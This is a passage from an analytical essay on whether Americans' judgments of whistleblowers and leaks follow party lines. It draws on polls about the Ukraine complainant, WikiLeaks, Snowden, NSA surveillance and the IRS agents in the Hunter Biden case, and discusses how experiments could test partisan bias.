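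There are signs that Republicans became less willing to protect the whistleblower's identity. Michigan Public (2019) reported in October that 59% of Americans, including about a third of Republicans, wanted it protected. By November the Republican share was no higher than 22%, while the national figure had fallen only three points. Figures for one party's supporters in a poll of this size are typically uncertain by five or six points, so chance could explain some of the drop. If the drop was real, Republicans may have been following their leaders, or they may have been reacting to press reports about the complainant's Democratic ties, which would be a good-faith reason to want the person identified. The impeachment testimony should not have mattered much, because what Trump did has little bearing on whether to identify the person who reported it.

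Americans were divided over the whistleblower's anonymity even before that fight hardened. On 27 September YouGov (2019) asked 1,504 adults whether *The New York Times* had been right to publish details of the whistleblower's professional background, and they split almost evenly, 40% to 38%. Respondents had to weigh the whistleblower's safety against a newspaper's freedom to report, and it was less clear which answer favored which party.

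### Why both parties wanted testimony

Most Democrats and most Republicans did agree that the whistleblower should testify before Congress. Three-quarters of respondents, including a majority of Republicans, said so in a Marist telephone poll of 864 adults, according to Michigan Public's *Poll* of late September. Marist conducted the poll on the night of 25 September, after the White House had published the call record but before the complaint came out.

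Democrats and Republicans who wanted the whistleblower to testify may have hoped for different results. A Democrat could expect the complainant to repeat the allegations under oath, name the White House officials who had supplied them and lead investigators to more evidence. A Republican could expect hard questions to reveal that the complainant had not heard the call, had relied on colleagues and had political reasons to complain. These motives are an inference, since Marist did not ask why people wanted testimony, but they fit what Republican leaders were arguing. Five days after the poll, McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan wrote to Atkinson about the complaint's second-hand sources. People of either party might also have wanted to hear from the whistleblower simply because the complaint was still secret on the evening of the poll and they could not read it.

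People disagreed slightly more about how the whistleblower should testify. HarrisX surveyed 1,000 registered voters online on 6–7 October for the newspaper The Hill. Bonn reported in *Poll* that 51% wanted public testimony, 35% preferred a private committee hearing and 14% wanted no testimony. A small majority of Republicans, 54%, favoured a public hearing. Democrats were divided, with 48% for a public hearing and 43% for a private one, which would have made it easier to keep the whistleblower's name secret.

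Democrats and Republicans were only six points apart on public testimony, the smallest gap on any question about the complainant for which a pollster published figures for both parties. Five weeks later they were at least 61 points apart on whether to reveal the complainant's name. The gap on a question can be small despite strong partisan feeling if each party wants the same thing for its own reasons.

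### A rule and its breach

Monmouth University Poll's *Impeachment Support Up Slightly But Trump Job Rating Steady* (2019) reports a telephone survey of 1,161 adults conducted between 23 and 29 September. The pollsters asked about procedure rather than the whistleblower. Their two questions about the complaint's route to Congress covered what Maguire had done and the rule he was supposed to follow.

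On the first question, 64% called it inappropriate for the director of national intelligence to keep the complaint from Congress, including 85% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 46% of Republicans. Another 29% of Republicans called it appropriate, and the rest were unsure or said it depended. On the second question, pollsters told people that the director must report most whistleblower complaints to the congressional intelligence committees, then asked whether there should be an exception for complaints about the president. Overall, 77% wanted no exception, including 88% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

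The two results are easier to compare than results from different polls because the same people answered both questions in the same interview. Democrats scarcely distinguished between the rule and the case. Among Republicans, support for the rule was 16 points higher than disapproval of the one breach Monmouth asked about. Loyalty could explain this gap, if some Republicans believed in the rule but excused their own side for breaking it. A careful reading of the law could also explain it. The Justice Department had concluded that the duty to report did not cover this complaint, so a person could reject a special exception for presidents and still think Maguire had acted properly. But few respondents are likely to have known the legal argument in detail, so loyalty, or at least trust in the administration, probably explains most of the 16 points.

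Monmouth also asked whether Trump had probably mentioned the possibility of investigating the Bidens on the call, which the White House record could settle. Eighty-five per cent of Democrats said he probably had, but only 40% of Republicans agreed. Some interviews took place before the record came out on 25 September, so not everyone who answered wrongly could have seen it. But among Republicans who had heard a lot about the matter, 29% still said Trump had probably not mentioned it. Patrick Murray, who directed the poll, blamed "partisan tribalism". Some respondents may have answered to support their party, and others may have been sincerely confused by the week's news. The 45-point gap on this factual question was wider than the gap on whether Maguire had done wrong. Disagreement about whether the reported event happened will explain some of the disagreement about the person who reported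 it.

Opinion also shifted in the week's interviews as the story spread. Monmouth reweighted the interviews in three batches by date. Between the first batch and the last, the share who had heard a lot about the call rose from 39% to 58%, and the share who thought it appropriate for a president to make such a request of a foreign leader rose from 13% to 26%. Murray read this as people "digging in to partisan talking points". He may be right, since the president's allies were defending the request by then. But the call record came out in the middle of the same week, and some people may have found the words milder than they had expected. Monmouth did not publish the batches by party, and it cautioned that it had not designed each batch to be representative.

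### Support for whistleblower protection in general

A year later, the parties were much closer on a question that named no one. Marist polled 1,152 adults by telephone on 11–16 September 2020 for Whistleblower Network News, an online newspaper that campaigns on whistleblowing. Interviewers asked whether there should be stronger legal protections for federal employees who report fraud in government programmes, and 86% agreed (Whistleblower Network News, *Marist Survey Results*, 2020). *Candidate's Position on Increased Whistleblower Protections Influences 44% of Likely Voters* (Popovich, 2020) reports agreement among 94% of Democrats, 88% of independents and 78% of Republicans.

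The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, concluded from this that the impeachment fight "has not caused a partisan split" on protecting federal employees (*Marist Poll*, 2020). The result supports that up to a point, because 78% of Republicans would not have backed stronger protections if the party had turned against whistleblowers altogether. But one poll taken afterward cannot show whether opinion changed. Republican support might have been 90% before 2019, or 70%. Poll respondents also tend to agree with statements put to them, particularly ones that oppose harming people who report fraud.

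The parties differed more when Marist asked about voting. Marist Poll's *Whistleblower News Network Survey* (2020) asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a candidate for Congress who supported stronger laws to protect employees who report corporate fraud. Fifty-six per cent of Democrats said yes, as did 45% of independents and 27% of Republicans. Popovich described most voters across the parties as more likely to support such a candidate, but that was true only of Democrats. Most Republicans, 63%, said it would make no difference, and only 4% of each party's supporters said they would be less likely to vote for the candidate. Republicans seem to have agreed with the idea but cared less about it, which would make them easier to sway if their leaders opposed it.

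Republican leaders did take the other side in Congress. In September 2022 the House passed the Whistleblower Protection Improvement Act, which would have banned retaliatory investigations of federal whistleblowers and let them take their cases to a jury. Only two Republicans voted for it, according to *Republican Voters Also Want More Protections for Whistleblowers*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The group had surveyed 600 likely voters in Michigan and Ohio the year before, and 85% of the Republicans in Ohio and 82% in Michigan said that better protection for people who report corruption would be an effective way to prevent it. The group concluded that Republican politicians were out of step with their voters. That is plausible, but the samples in each state were small, and Republicans who thought better protection would be effective may still have disliked other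 provisions of the bill.

Broad public sympathy did not necessarily reassure the people whom whistleblower laws protect. The Government Business Council, a research group attached to the magazine Government Executive, surveyed 691 federal employees and published the results in December 2019. Half felt that the public argument over the Ukraine whistleblower had harmed their safety, the National Law Review reported. Nineteen percent said Trump's attacks on the complainant made them much less likely to report wrongdoing, and another 15% said somewhat less likely. These are stated intentions, and some employees may have been expressing their opinion of Trump. If even a fraction of them meant it, however, the partisan treatment of one whistleblower discouraged potential later ones, whichever party they might have accused.

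### How the question changes the gap

The figures below show the distance between Democrats and Republicans on each question for which a pollster published both parties' answers:

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the complainant's identity | Marist, November 2019 | 83% | 22% at most | 61 or more |
| The complainant is a patriot | Ipsos, October 2019 | 71% | 21% | 50 |
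| Withholding the complaint was not appropriate | Monmouth, September 2019 | 85% | 46% | 39 |
| More likely to vote for a candidate who backs protection | Marist, September 2020 | 56% | 27% | 29 |
| The complainant is a traitor | Ipsos, October 2019 | 10% | 36% | 26 |
| No exception to the reporting rule for a president | Monmouth, September 2019 | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Stronger legal protection for federal whistleblowers | Marist, September 2020 | 94% | 78% | 16 |
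| The complainant should testify in public | HarrisX, October 2019 | 48% | 54% | 6 |

The partisan gap generally narrows as the question moves from the complainant to the procedure and then to the principle. One obvious reason is that party loyalty matters less when the question doesn't involve an accusation against a president. But general questions also ask about something different. Marist's 2020 question concerned employees "who report fraud", so it assumed there was wrongdoing, whereas in 2019 the parties disputed whether there had been any. A Republican could, without contradiction, support every protection for people who expose fraud and deny that the Ukraine complainant had exposed any.

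The exceptions to the pattern come from the answer choices. On a single Ipsos question, the party gap is 50 points for "patriot" but 26 for "traitor", because so many Republicans chose neither. A journalist could accurately quote the first figure to describe a bitterly divided country or the second to describe a mild disagreement. The polls also differ in date, method and sample, so a difference of a few points between two rows means little.

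A general figure therefore doesn't reliably predict how people will react to a particular disclosure. Advocates still use the 2020 poll that way. The National Whistleblower Center cites it in its campaign for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect people who report dangers at AI companies. The poll is good evidence that voters in both parties like the idea of such protection, but it does not show that they would side with a specific employee who accused a company or an official they supported.

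### One accused party

All the polls about the complainant concerned a complaint against a Republican president, so they cannot show whether the parties would switch positions under a Democratic one. The 50-point gap on "patriot" could come from party loyalty, a lasting difference in how the parties view whistleblowers, or both.

A rough guess at the standing difference between the parties, based on Marist's question about legal protection, is 16 points. If that is right, loyalty accounts for the other 34 points of the 50-point gap, and Republicans would be 18 points more likely than Democrats to say "patriot" about someone who had accused a Democrat (16 − 34 = −18). But Marist's question wasn't about whether the whistleblower was a patriot, and it was asked after the impeachment, which might already have changed opinion. If the standing difference were 40 points, loyalty would account for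 10, and Democrats would still be 30 points more likely to say "patriot" (40 − 10 = 30).

It is also hard to tell from these polls what caused the gap. In November, Marist asked whether the impeachment testimony and evidence had affected people's views. Eighty-six per cent of Democrats said they were now more likely to support impeachment, and 83% of Republicans said they were less likely to. Miringoff called this "more about reinforcement than persuasion". Motivated reasoning could explain these answers, with each party drawing its preferred conclusion from the same witnesses. But most of these people had taken sides before the hearings began, and a Republican who already opposed impeachment could only express that opposition by answering "less likely". Others may have updated honestly from different starting points, or taken their reading of the hearings from their own party's leaders.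 When Marist asked whether any new information might change their position, 25% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans said it could.

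## Do judgments reverse when the other party is harmed?

In an ideal test of party loyalty, the same people would answer the same question about two disclosures, one that hurt Democrats and one that hurt Republicans, with equally good evidence for each. No pair of real American cases comes near this. The closest pair concerns presidential secrecy in general rather than any one whistleblower.

### The same people before and after the 2016 election

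The political scientist Daniel Berliner's *Partisan Context and Procedural Values* (2020) uses the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, a large academic survey that interviewed Americans shortly before the 2016 presidential election and again in the weeks after it. Both times, the survey asked whether it should become easier or harder for the president to withhold documents from the public, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher numbers meant harder. 789 people answered both times.

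If Republicans in a 2013 poll disagree with Republicans in a 2006 poll, some of the difference may arise because different people call themselves Republicans. This problem affects most comparisons across presidencies. A *panel* avoids it by questioning the same people twice, so researchers can measure how much each person's answer changed.

Before the election, Barack Obama was president and most forecasters expected another Democrat, Hillary Clinton, to succeed him. After Trump won, Democrats' support for tighter limits on secrecy rose and Republicans' fell. The averages and correlations in Berliner's appendix imply a rise of about 5 points and a fall of about 3.

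Those shifts are modest on a 100-point scale. Republicans unexpectedly started higher, at about 62 before the election compared with about 54 for Democrats, and both were at about 60 after it. Across the whole sample, the parties converged but did not trade places, though Berliner's term for the change, a partisan "flip", is fair in that the two groups moved in opposite directions. In the notation used earlier for the Ukraine polls, the gap changes by 4*c* when the party concerned changes, so a change of about 8 points puts *c*, the effect of loyalty, at about 2 points on this scale.

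Individual answers changed far more than that. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was only 0.23, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same order. A third of respondents moved at least 10 points towards tighter limits, and many moved as far the other way. Party explains only about 1% of the variation in these changes. Many people probably had no settled view on presidential documents and picked a new number each time.

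### Why the shift appeared among the well informed

The survey also included factual questions about politics, from which Berliner built a knowledge score from 0 to 8. The partisan shift appeared only among people with higher scores. In one statistical model, among people who scored 8, the odds of moving towards tighter limits were about a fifth as high for Republicans as for Democrats. For example, if half of these Democrats moved towards tighter limits, about 18% of these Republicans did. Among people who scored 4, the odds for Republicans were about four-fifths of those for Democrats, a small difference. At the very bottom of the scale, the estimated odds were higher for Republicans, but this estimate is imprecise.

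Interest in the news gave much the same result as knowledge. Age, education, income and sex did not, so knowledge does not seem to be a stand-in for any of them.

Taber and Lodge's students, described earlier, showed a similar pattern. The best informed were the most biased in rating arguments. Taber and Lodge would explain this by saying that knowledge gives people the means to defend a conclusion they prefer. A simpler explanation may be enough here. To give a partisan answer, a person must see that a question about "the President" is now about Trump and that secrecy will now protect the other side or their own. People who pay little attention to politics may not make that connection. Low scorers also probably gave more random answers, which would hide any shift.

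The change can also be reasonable. Someone who trusted Obama and distrusted Trump had grounds to want more limits in December than in October. *Partisan Context and Procedural Values* describes attitudes to such rules as depending on who is in power, which is true of a careful citizen as well as a biased one. But rules on secrecy stay in force after the president people wanted them for leaves office.

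Berliner tested several other explanations, including a general change of mood about official secrecy. Such a change should also have affected answers to an identical survey question about the governor of each respondent's state. But party did not predict how those answers changed, even when Berliner left out the twelve states that elected a governor that year.

A second possible explanation was regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer once to give a milder one next time. Republicans had started higher, so some of their fall might have happened anyway. When Berliner controlled for the first answer, the party difference shrank by roughly a third and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero in the simplest model, though the pattern by knowledge remained. Berliner correctly points out that the first answer already contains much of the effect of party,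 so controlling for it removes some of what the study is trying to measure. Even so, the estimate for the whole sample is less certain than the word "flip" suggests.

People who only leaned towards a party shifted their judgments a lot, while strong partisans shifted theirs less. This fits the loyalty account badly, because if attachment to a party drove the change, the most attached should have shifted the most. Perhaps strong partisans had firmer views on secrecy to begin with.

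This is still the most comparable evidence of its kind, because the same people answered the same question on the same scale only weeks apart. But it is indirect evidence about whistleblowing, because nobody had disclosed anything. Someone who wants it to be harder for Trump to keep secrets would not necessarily admire an official who discloses them. Obama was also still in office during the second round of interviews, so people were reacting to the prospect of Trump's presidency.

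### WikiLeaks from the cables to the Clinton campaign

WikiLeaks, the website founded by Julian Assange, publishes documents that other people have taken. Assange was not a whistleblower in the sense used here because he did not belong to the organisations he exposed, though Chelsea Manning, the army intelligence analyst behind the site's 2010 releases, was an insider. Public opinion of the site is relevant because pollsters kept asking about it as its targets changed.

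In July 2010 WikiLeaks published military records from the war in Afghanistan, most of them from George W. Bush's presidency. That November it began to publish State Department cables, which embarrassed the Obama administration and its secretary of state, Hillary Clinton. Republicans were much more hostile to the cables than Democrats were, the opposite of what we would expect if people liked leaks that hurt the other party. Among people following the story, 75% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats said the release harmed the public interest, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Say WikiLeaks Release Harms Public Interest* (2010). The gap on the same question about the war records was only eight points.

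Other polls that winter had similar results. Langer Research Associates reported that 74% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats wanted Assange charged with a crime. In a CBS News poll, 74% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats said the cables would hurt the United States. In a later CBS News poll, 36% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats called WikiLeaks treasonous. Republicans seem to have viewed the cables as an attack on the country rather than on Clinton.

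That changed in 2016. WikiLeaks published emails taken from the Democratic National Committee in July, then released emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, throughout the last month of the campaign. American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was behind the theft. YouGov's *Turnaround in public opinion on latest Wikileaks* (2016) compared its own October poll on the Podesta emails with Pew's figures on the cables. The table adds Pew's figures for the war records and for Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013.

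| Release | Whom it exposed | Democrats who said it harmed the public interest | Republicans who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan war records, 2010 | The military, mostly under Bush | 44% | 52% |
| State Department cables, 2010 | The Obama administration and foreign governments | 53% | 75% |
| Snowden's NSA documents, 2013 | A programme run under Bush and Obama | 44% | 45% |
| Podesta emails, 2016 | Clinton's campaign | 48% | 12% |

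Pew interviewed people by telephone, YouGov surveyed them online, and the questions were not identical, so small differences between rows mean little. But the changes in method and questions cannot explain a fall as large as 75% to 12%.

The Economist and YouGov asked several times whether people had a favourable opinion of WikiLeaks. In summer 2013, unfavourable views outnumbered favourable ones by 47 points among Republicans and by 3 points among Democrats, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Russia, Putin, WikiLeaks aren’t so bad, GOP voters say*. By December 2016, favourable views led by 27 points among Republicans, while unfavourable views led by 28 points among Democrats. This looks like the clearest reversal in the record.

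Yet the Democratic Party was harmed in both 2010 and 2016. In 2010 a Democratic administration lost control of the country's secrets, and in 2016 a Democratic candidate lost control of her campaign's private correspondence. The accused party stayed the same, so the case shows Republicans changing their minds once the harm to their opponents was direct and a presidential election was at stake.

Principle can explain part of this. A person could oppose leaking military secrets and accept leaking campaign emails. Democrats could also cite Russia's part in the theft as a new reason to distrust the publisher. But Republicans mostly did not accept that Russia was involved. In The Economist/YouGov poll of December 2016, 57% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans held the Russian government responsible. The parties disagreed about a fact relevant to judging the leak, as they did about what Trump had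 said to Zelensky.

Another question in the December poll makes it harder to explain these judgments by principle alone. In it, 57% of Republicans said the media should not report stories based on illegally obtained information, but 53% had a favourable opinion of WikiLeaks, whose best-known recent material was stolen. At least one Republican in ten must therefore have held both views, and the true share is probably larger. Democrats showed the reverse pattern, as 52% would let the media use illegally obtained information but 53% disliked WikiLeaks. These views need not be contradictory, because someone can dislike Assange and still defend a newspaper's right to print, but people's views on publishing illegally obtained information were a poor guide to their opinion of WikiLeaks.

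It is harder to tell whether Republicans were following Trump or enjoying the emails. Trump told a North Carolina crowd in mid-October, "Boy, we love WikiLeaks!", and The Spokesman-Review noted that other Republicans, including Trump critics such as Paul Ryan, promoted the revelations. But *Americans and Trump part ways over Russia* (Frankovic, 2016) dated the first division between the parties to the summer, before that speech. Material that Republicans liked and a cue from their party arrived within a few months of each other, so polls spaced this far apart cannot separate their effects.

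### Snowden, on whom the parties agreed

The Snowden case is a useful check on the WikiLeaks figures because he was an insider and the same pollsters asked about him. Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) reported that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats thought the leak served the public interest. In each party, 59% of supporters wanted the government to prosecute him.

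Three and a half years later, the parties still agreed about Snowden in the same Economist/YouGov poll that showed a wide partisan split over WikiLeaks. He was viewed favourably by 41% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats, while 32% and 33% favoured prosecuting him. So the Republicans who had warmed to WikiLeaks had changed their minds about that publisher and its recent publications, not about leakers in general.

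Party mattered little in judgments of Snowden. He exposed a programme that had grown under a Republican president and continued under a Democratic one, so neither side could enjoy the disclosure at the other's expense. Leaders of both parties also denounced him, so partisans lacked their usual cues. But a gap of zero could also mean, by the earlier arithmetic, that loyalty and a standing difference between the parties cancelled out, and one case can't exclude that.

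Age and divisions within each party split opinion far more than party did. In the Pew Research Center survey, 60% of people under 30 thought the leak served the public interest, against 36% of those 65 and older. Among Republicans and those who leaned Republican, 56% of supporters of the Tea Party, a movement against big government, thought so, compared with 42% of the rest. Among Democrats, 57% of liberals thought so, compared with 45% of moderates and conservatives. Yet 65% of Tea Party supporters disapproved of the surveillance itself, while 52% of liberal Democrats approved of it.

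The leaker's own conduct may also have mattered. In late June 2013 Snowden flew from Hong Kong to Moscow. YouGov reported that Republicans, who a week earlier had been more likely to oppose prosecuting him than to favour it, now supported prosecution, and suggested the journey as a possible reason. The journey would be a sensible reason to think worse of him, whichever party he had embarrassed.

### Surveillance under Bush and under Obama

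Opinion about the surveillance itself did shift in both parties. In January 2006, soon after the press revealed that the Bush administration was intercepting calls without warrants, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats called such monitoring acceptable. In June 2013, with Obama in office, the figures were 52% and 64%, according to Talking Points Memo's *56 Percent Of Americans Say Phone Tracking Is Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013). Gallup (2013), asking its own questions, found that the two parties had "essentially flipped their attitudes".

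The 2013 poll, reported in Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013), described a different programme from the one in the 2006 question. The 2006 question was about listening to the calls and reading the emails of suspected terrorists "without first getting court approval", while the 2013 question was about secret court orders to track the calls of millions of Americans. A Democrat who cared about court approval could honestly prefer the programme under Obama, and a Republican who objected to watching innocent people could honestly prefer the one under Bush. The difference in wording alone could, in principle, explain the direction of both shifts.

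A question about people's own privacy is a better comparison. In May 2006 Gallup asked people whether they would feel their privacy had been violated if they learned that their telephone company had given the government their records. In June 2013 Pew Research Center asked a similar question about the government collecting data on their phone and internet activity:

| Would feel their privacy had been violated | May 2006, under Bush | June 2013, under Obama | Change |
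|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 28% | 68% | +40 |
| Democrats | 77% | 53% | −24 |
| Independents | 61% | 69% | +8 |

Independents moved only eight points, which roughly shows how much the wording, the addition of the internet and seven years of events affected people without a party. Republicans moved five times as far, and Democrats moved in the opposite direction. It's hard to see what besides party could explain this. These were separate samples, so some of the people had changed, and the Tea Party had made Republicans warier of government. But the Tea Party arose largely in opposition to Obama, so its influence was hardly independent of party.

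People who feel their privacy has been violated are also judging whoever is looking. People commonly let a friend read what they would hide from a stranger, so trust in the president may reasonably affect that judgment. As with secrecy, people who change their view have not necessarily reasoned badly.

The reversal on surveillance and the agreement about Snowden come from the same 2013 interviews. In them, 58% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data, but the parties were a point apart on the leak that had revealed it. People's views of a programme can follow the party in charge while their views of the person who exposed it do not. This makes the surveillance polls, often cited as the classic case of partisan inconsistency, poor evidence of how the public treats whistleblowers.

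### The IRS agents and Hunter Biden

Gary Shapley and Joseph Ziegler were clearly whistleblowers, and their accusation reflected badly on Democrats. Both were criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and Ziegler had opened the inquiry into Hunter Biden's taxes in 2018. In spring 2023 they told the House Ways and Means Committee that Justice Department officials had delayed or blocked ordinary steps in the case, such as searches, and had resisted serious charges against the president's son.

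Shapley also said that David Weiss, the federal prosecutor in charge, told colleagues at a meeting in October 2022 that he did not have the final say on charges. Shapley described the meeting in an email to his superiors that day. Weiss and the attorney general, Merrick Garland, denied that anyone had limited Weiss's authority, and an FBI supervisor who attended the meeting told Congress that they left still believing Weiss could bring the case.

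The committee's Republican majority published the agents' testimony in June 2023 over Democratic objections. The next month both men testified in public before the House Oversight Committee, and Republicans praised their courage. Jim Jordan, who in 2019 had signed the letter attacking the Ukraine complaint as second-hand, used Shapley's account to press the Justice Department for answers. Democrats, led on the committee by Jamie Raskin, argued that agents often want tougher charges than prosecutors think they can prove. They also pointed out repeatedly that Trump had appointed Weiss.

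Ziegler told the committee that he was a Democrat, and added that his credibility should rest on his work, not his politics. By the Bayesian reasoning set out earlier, his party does matter a little, because a Democrat is unlikely to accuse a Democratic administration out of hostility alone. Republicans cited his affiliation as a reason to believe him, four years after citing the Ukraine complainant's as a reason for doubt. Democrats in Congress did not become noticeably more receptive, which suggests that the agents' politics had never been the main reason Democrats doubted them.

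Later events supported the agents' view that the evidence justified more than misdemeanour charges. Hunter Biden's plea agreement with Weiss, for two misdemeanour tax offences, collapsed in July 2023. In December Weiss, by then a special counsel, charged him with nine tax offences, three of them felonies. Biden pleaded guilty in September 2024, and his father pardoned him that December. The felony charges do not show that prosecutors had held back for political reasons, and some of the delays the agents complained of dated from 2020, when Trump was president.

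The two men had complained of retaliation after the IRS took their team off the case in May 2023. In March 2025 Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made them senior advisers, and Shapley also became deputy chief of the agency's criminal investigation division. In April the administration named Shapley acting commissioner of the IRS, though Bessent replaced him within days. Atkinson had lost his job after the Ukraine complaint. An administration can promote people it thinks were wrongly punished, but officials considering a disclosure will notice whom it promotes.

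This evidence concerns only politicians. The pollsters who asked whether the Ukraine complainant was a patriot or deserved anonymity do not appear to have asked matching questions about Shapley and Ziegler, so we don't know whether ordinary Democrats and Republicans switched positions as their representatives did. The behaviour of members of Congress is a poor guide to that of voters, because their jobs depend on their party's fortunes and they are the kind of people whom Little and Nunnari suspect of the most motivated reasoning.

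### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

Few of these comparisons change only the party. The table grades each one by how much else stayed the same.

| Comparison | What else differed | Comparability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential secrecy, before and after the 2016 election | Little, but nobody had disclosed anything | High | Small shifts in opposite directions, among the better informed |
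| Feeling that surveillance violates one's privacy, 2006 and 2013 | The people interviewed, the data collected and some wording | Moderate | Clear reversal |
| Whether surveillance is acceptable, 2006 and 2013 | The programme, the role of the courts and most of the wording | Low to moderate | Clear reversal |
| Opinion of WikiLeaks, 2010 to 2016 | The material, the source and the stakes, with Democrats exposed each time | Low | Republicans swung from hostile to favourable |
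| Congress on the Ukraine complainant and on the IRS agents | Nearly everything | Low | The parties' representatives changed places |

The most serious difference in the last row is the evidence. Shapley and Ziegler had first-hand knowledge of the investigation, but they had no single document, comparable to the Ukraine call record, that could settle whether prosecutors had acted from political motives. A fair-minded person could believe the Ukraine complainant and doubt the agents, or could find the agents more reliable because they had witnessed events directly. Reaching either conclusion does not by itself make a member of Congress a hypocrite.

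The information also came out in different ways. The complainant went to an inspector general, and the IRS agents went to congressional committees. Snowden gave classified documents to journalists and left the country. The people who took Podesta's emails had no right to them. Anyone who cares about proper channels can reasonably judge these people differently, and those judgments will sometimes match party lines by chance. The stakes also differed, since the Ukraine complaint could have led to a president's removal, while the IRS agents' testimony concerned the prosecution of a president's son.

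The choice of cases also matters, because pollsters and historians remember disclosures that the parties fought over, which are the most likely to show a reversal. Supporters of the two parties judged Snowden's leak almost identically, though, and it was the biggest of its decade. Pollsters may never have asked about many lesser-known whistleblowers in agencies that no party had reason to defend. To isolate the effect of the party label, a researcher has to assign it at random and keep the rest of the story the same.

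## Experiments that change which party is accused

Such an experiment needs only one short news story, in which an employee of a state agency tells an inspector that the governor's office has steered contracts to campaign donors. Researchers randomly choose whether each reader is told that the governor is a Democrat or a Republican, and keep every other word the same. They then ask whether readers believe the employee and whether they think the employee did the right thing.

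The answers fall into four groups, or *cells*, according to whether the reader is a Democrat or a Republican and which party the governor belongs to. The *party effect* is how much more often a party's supporters side with the employee when the governor is from the other party than when the governor is from their own. In the notation used for the polls, this effect equals 2*c*. The standing difference between the parties, *b*, drops out because the researcher compares each party's supporters only with one another.

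The design measures how much the party label matters, but not why. Readers may sincerely expect the other party's governors to be more corrupt. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised this objection to earlier experiments. A researcher could test for it by telling some readers the governor's party only after they had read the story, as in the order experiment by Little and Nunnari.

I'm not aware of a published experiment that matches this design exactly.

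### How many people it takes

In a cell of *n* people, chance alone typically shifts the share of "yes" answers by 0.5 ÷ √*n* when the true share is near 50%. The difference between the two party effects combines four such shares, so its typical chance error is 1 ÷ √*n*. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 times the typical chance error. To detect a 10-point difference, 2.8 ÷ √*n* must equal 0.10, so each cell needs about 784 people.

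| What the researcher wants to detect | People in each cell | People in all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| An average party effect of 10 points across both parties | 196 | 784 |
| A party effect of 10 points among one party's supporters | 392 | 1,568 |
| A 10-point difference between the two parties' effects | 784 | 3,136 |

Testing whether one party is more biased than the other takes four times as many participants as testing whether partisans are biased at all. Most experiments have only enough participants for the simpler test, although most arguments about hypocrisy are about which party is more biased.

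Researchers often use rating scales instead of yes-or-no questions, but the same numbers apply. A difference of ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question near 50% equals a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, so researchers can convert scale results into approximate percentage points. Measuring each person's opinion beforehand reduces the number of people needed.

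### A whistleblower story with different targets

The experiment closest in subject is by Duncan, Perryman and Shaughnessy (2021), in *Same Scandal, Different Standards*. The researchers wanted to know whether people change their standards for fair journalism to suit the case. They showed 591 people news coverage of a whistleblower scandal and varied the target of the accusation, the outlet that published the story, and how openly the editors explained themselves, in either a short note or a more elaborate one.

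Participants' views on which details journalists should reveal depended to some extent on the combination of their own ideology, the outlet and the target. The editors' openness also affected these views.

Wanting journalists to publish more about a whistleblower is different from disbelieving the whistleblower. A reader who suspects bias may want more details published, but so may one who believes the whistleblower and thinks the details will convince others. Others who believe the whistleblower may want the details withheld for safety. The experiment is closer to Marist's 2019 question about naming the Ukraine complainant than to any question about whether the complaint was true.

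Only 239 of the 591 participants passed the manipulation checks, questions testing whether they had noticed what differed between versions. Among those 239, people who saw the elaborate note wanted more details revealed than people who saw the short one (average ratings of 3.14 and 2.45). Duncan and colleagues found no other main effects in this group. A main effect is an average over everyone, though, so liberals and conservatives could have reacted to the target in opposite ways that cancelled out.

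It is hard to know whether to trust the results from all 591 people or only those from the 239 who passed the checks. Keeping the 352 who failed dilutes any effect, since someone who didn't notice the target can't react to it. Dropping them leaves an unusually attentive group, and if one version was easier to remember than another, the groups being compared are no longer random. The sample is also small for the purpose. Splitting 591 people by ideology and target gives about 148 per cell, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 23 points between the two sides' reactions. With 239 people, the difference would have to be about 36 points.

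*Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* did not vary the accused party, but its experiment bears on the standing difference *b*. Participants read one news story whose source was either a whistleblower or an official, and either a man or a woman. Conservatives trusted the whistleblower more than the official, while liberals did the opposite. These preliminary findings run against the 2019 and 2020 polls, in which Democrats were warmer towards whistleblowers. Both can be true if conservatives distrust officials more than they admire the people who report on them. In that case, the sign of *b* depends on whom the whistleblower is up against.

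### Allegations against a fictional congressman

Clarke, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan Bias in Responses to Sexual Misconduct Allegations Against Male Politicians*, did ask whether people believed the accuser. Participants read an invented news story in which a junior staffer complained to the party that Representative Doug Williams had touched her inappropriately. She fits the definition of a whistleblower used here.

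The researchers varied only the party label. Participants answered six questions, including how accurate they thought the staffer's account was, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for how legitimate the allegation seemed. They ran the experiment first with 341 people and then with 602, all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The first study also included a version that gave Williams no party.

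| Participants | Williams a Democrat | Williams a Republican | No party given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, smaller study | 5.37 | 5.68 | 5.35 |
| Republicans, smaller study | 5.21 | 4.84 | 4.86 |
| Democrats, larger study | 5.58 | 5.61 | not tested |
| Republicans, larger study | 5.14 | 4.76 | not tested |

In the smaller study, Clarke and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between how participants judged their own party's politician and the other party's. In the larger one, Republicans were biased and Democrats were not. The table shows that Republicans favoured their own side by nearly the same amount in both studies, 0.37 points in the smaller and 0.38 in the larger. The larger sample made it possible to distinguish this effect from chance. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the smaller study could not reliably detect an effect of the size it found.

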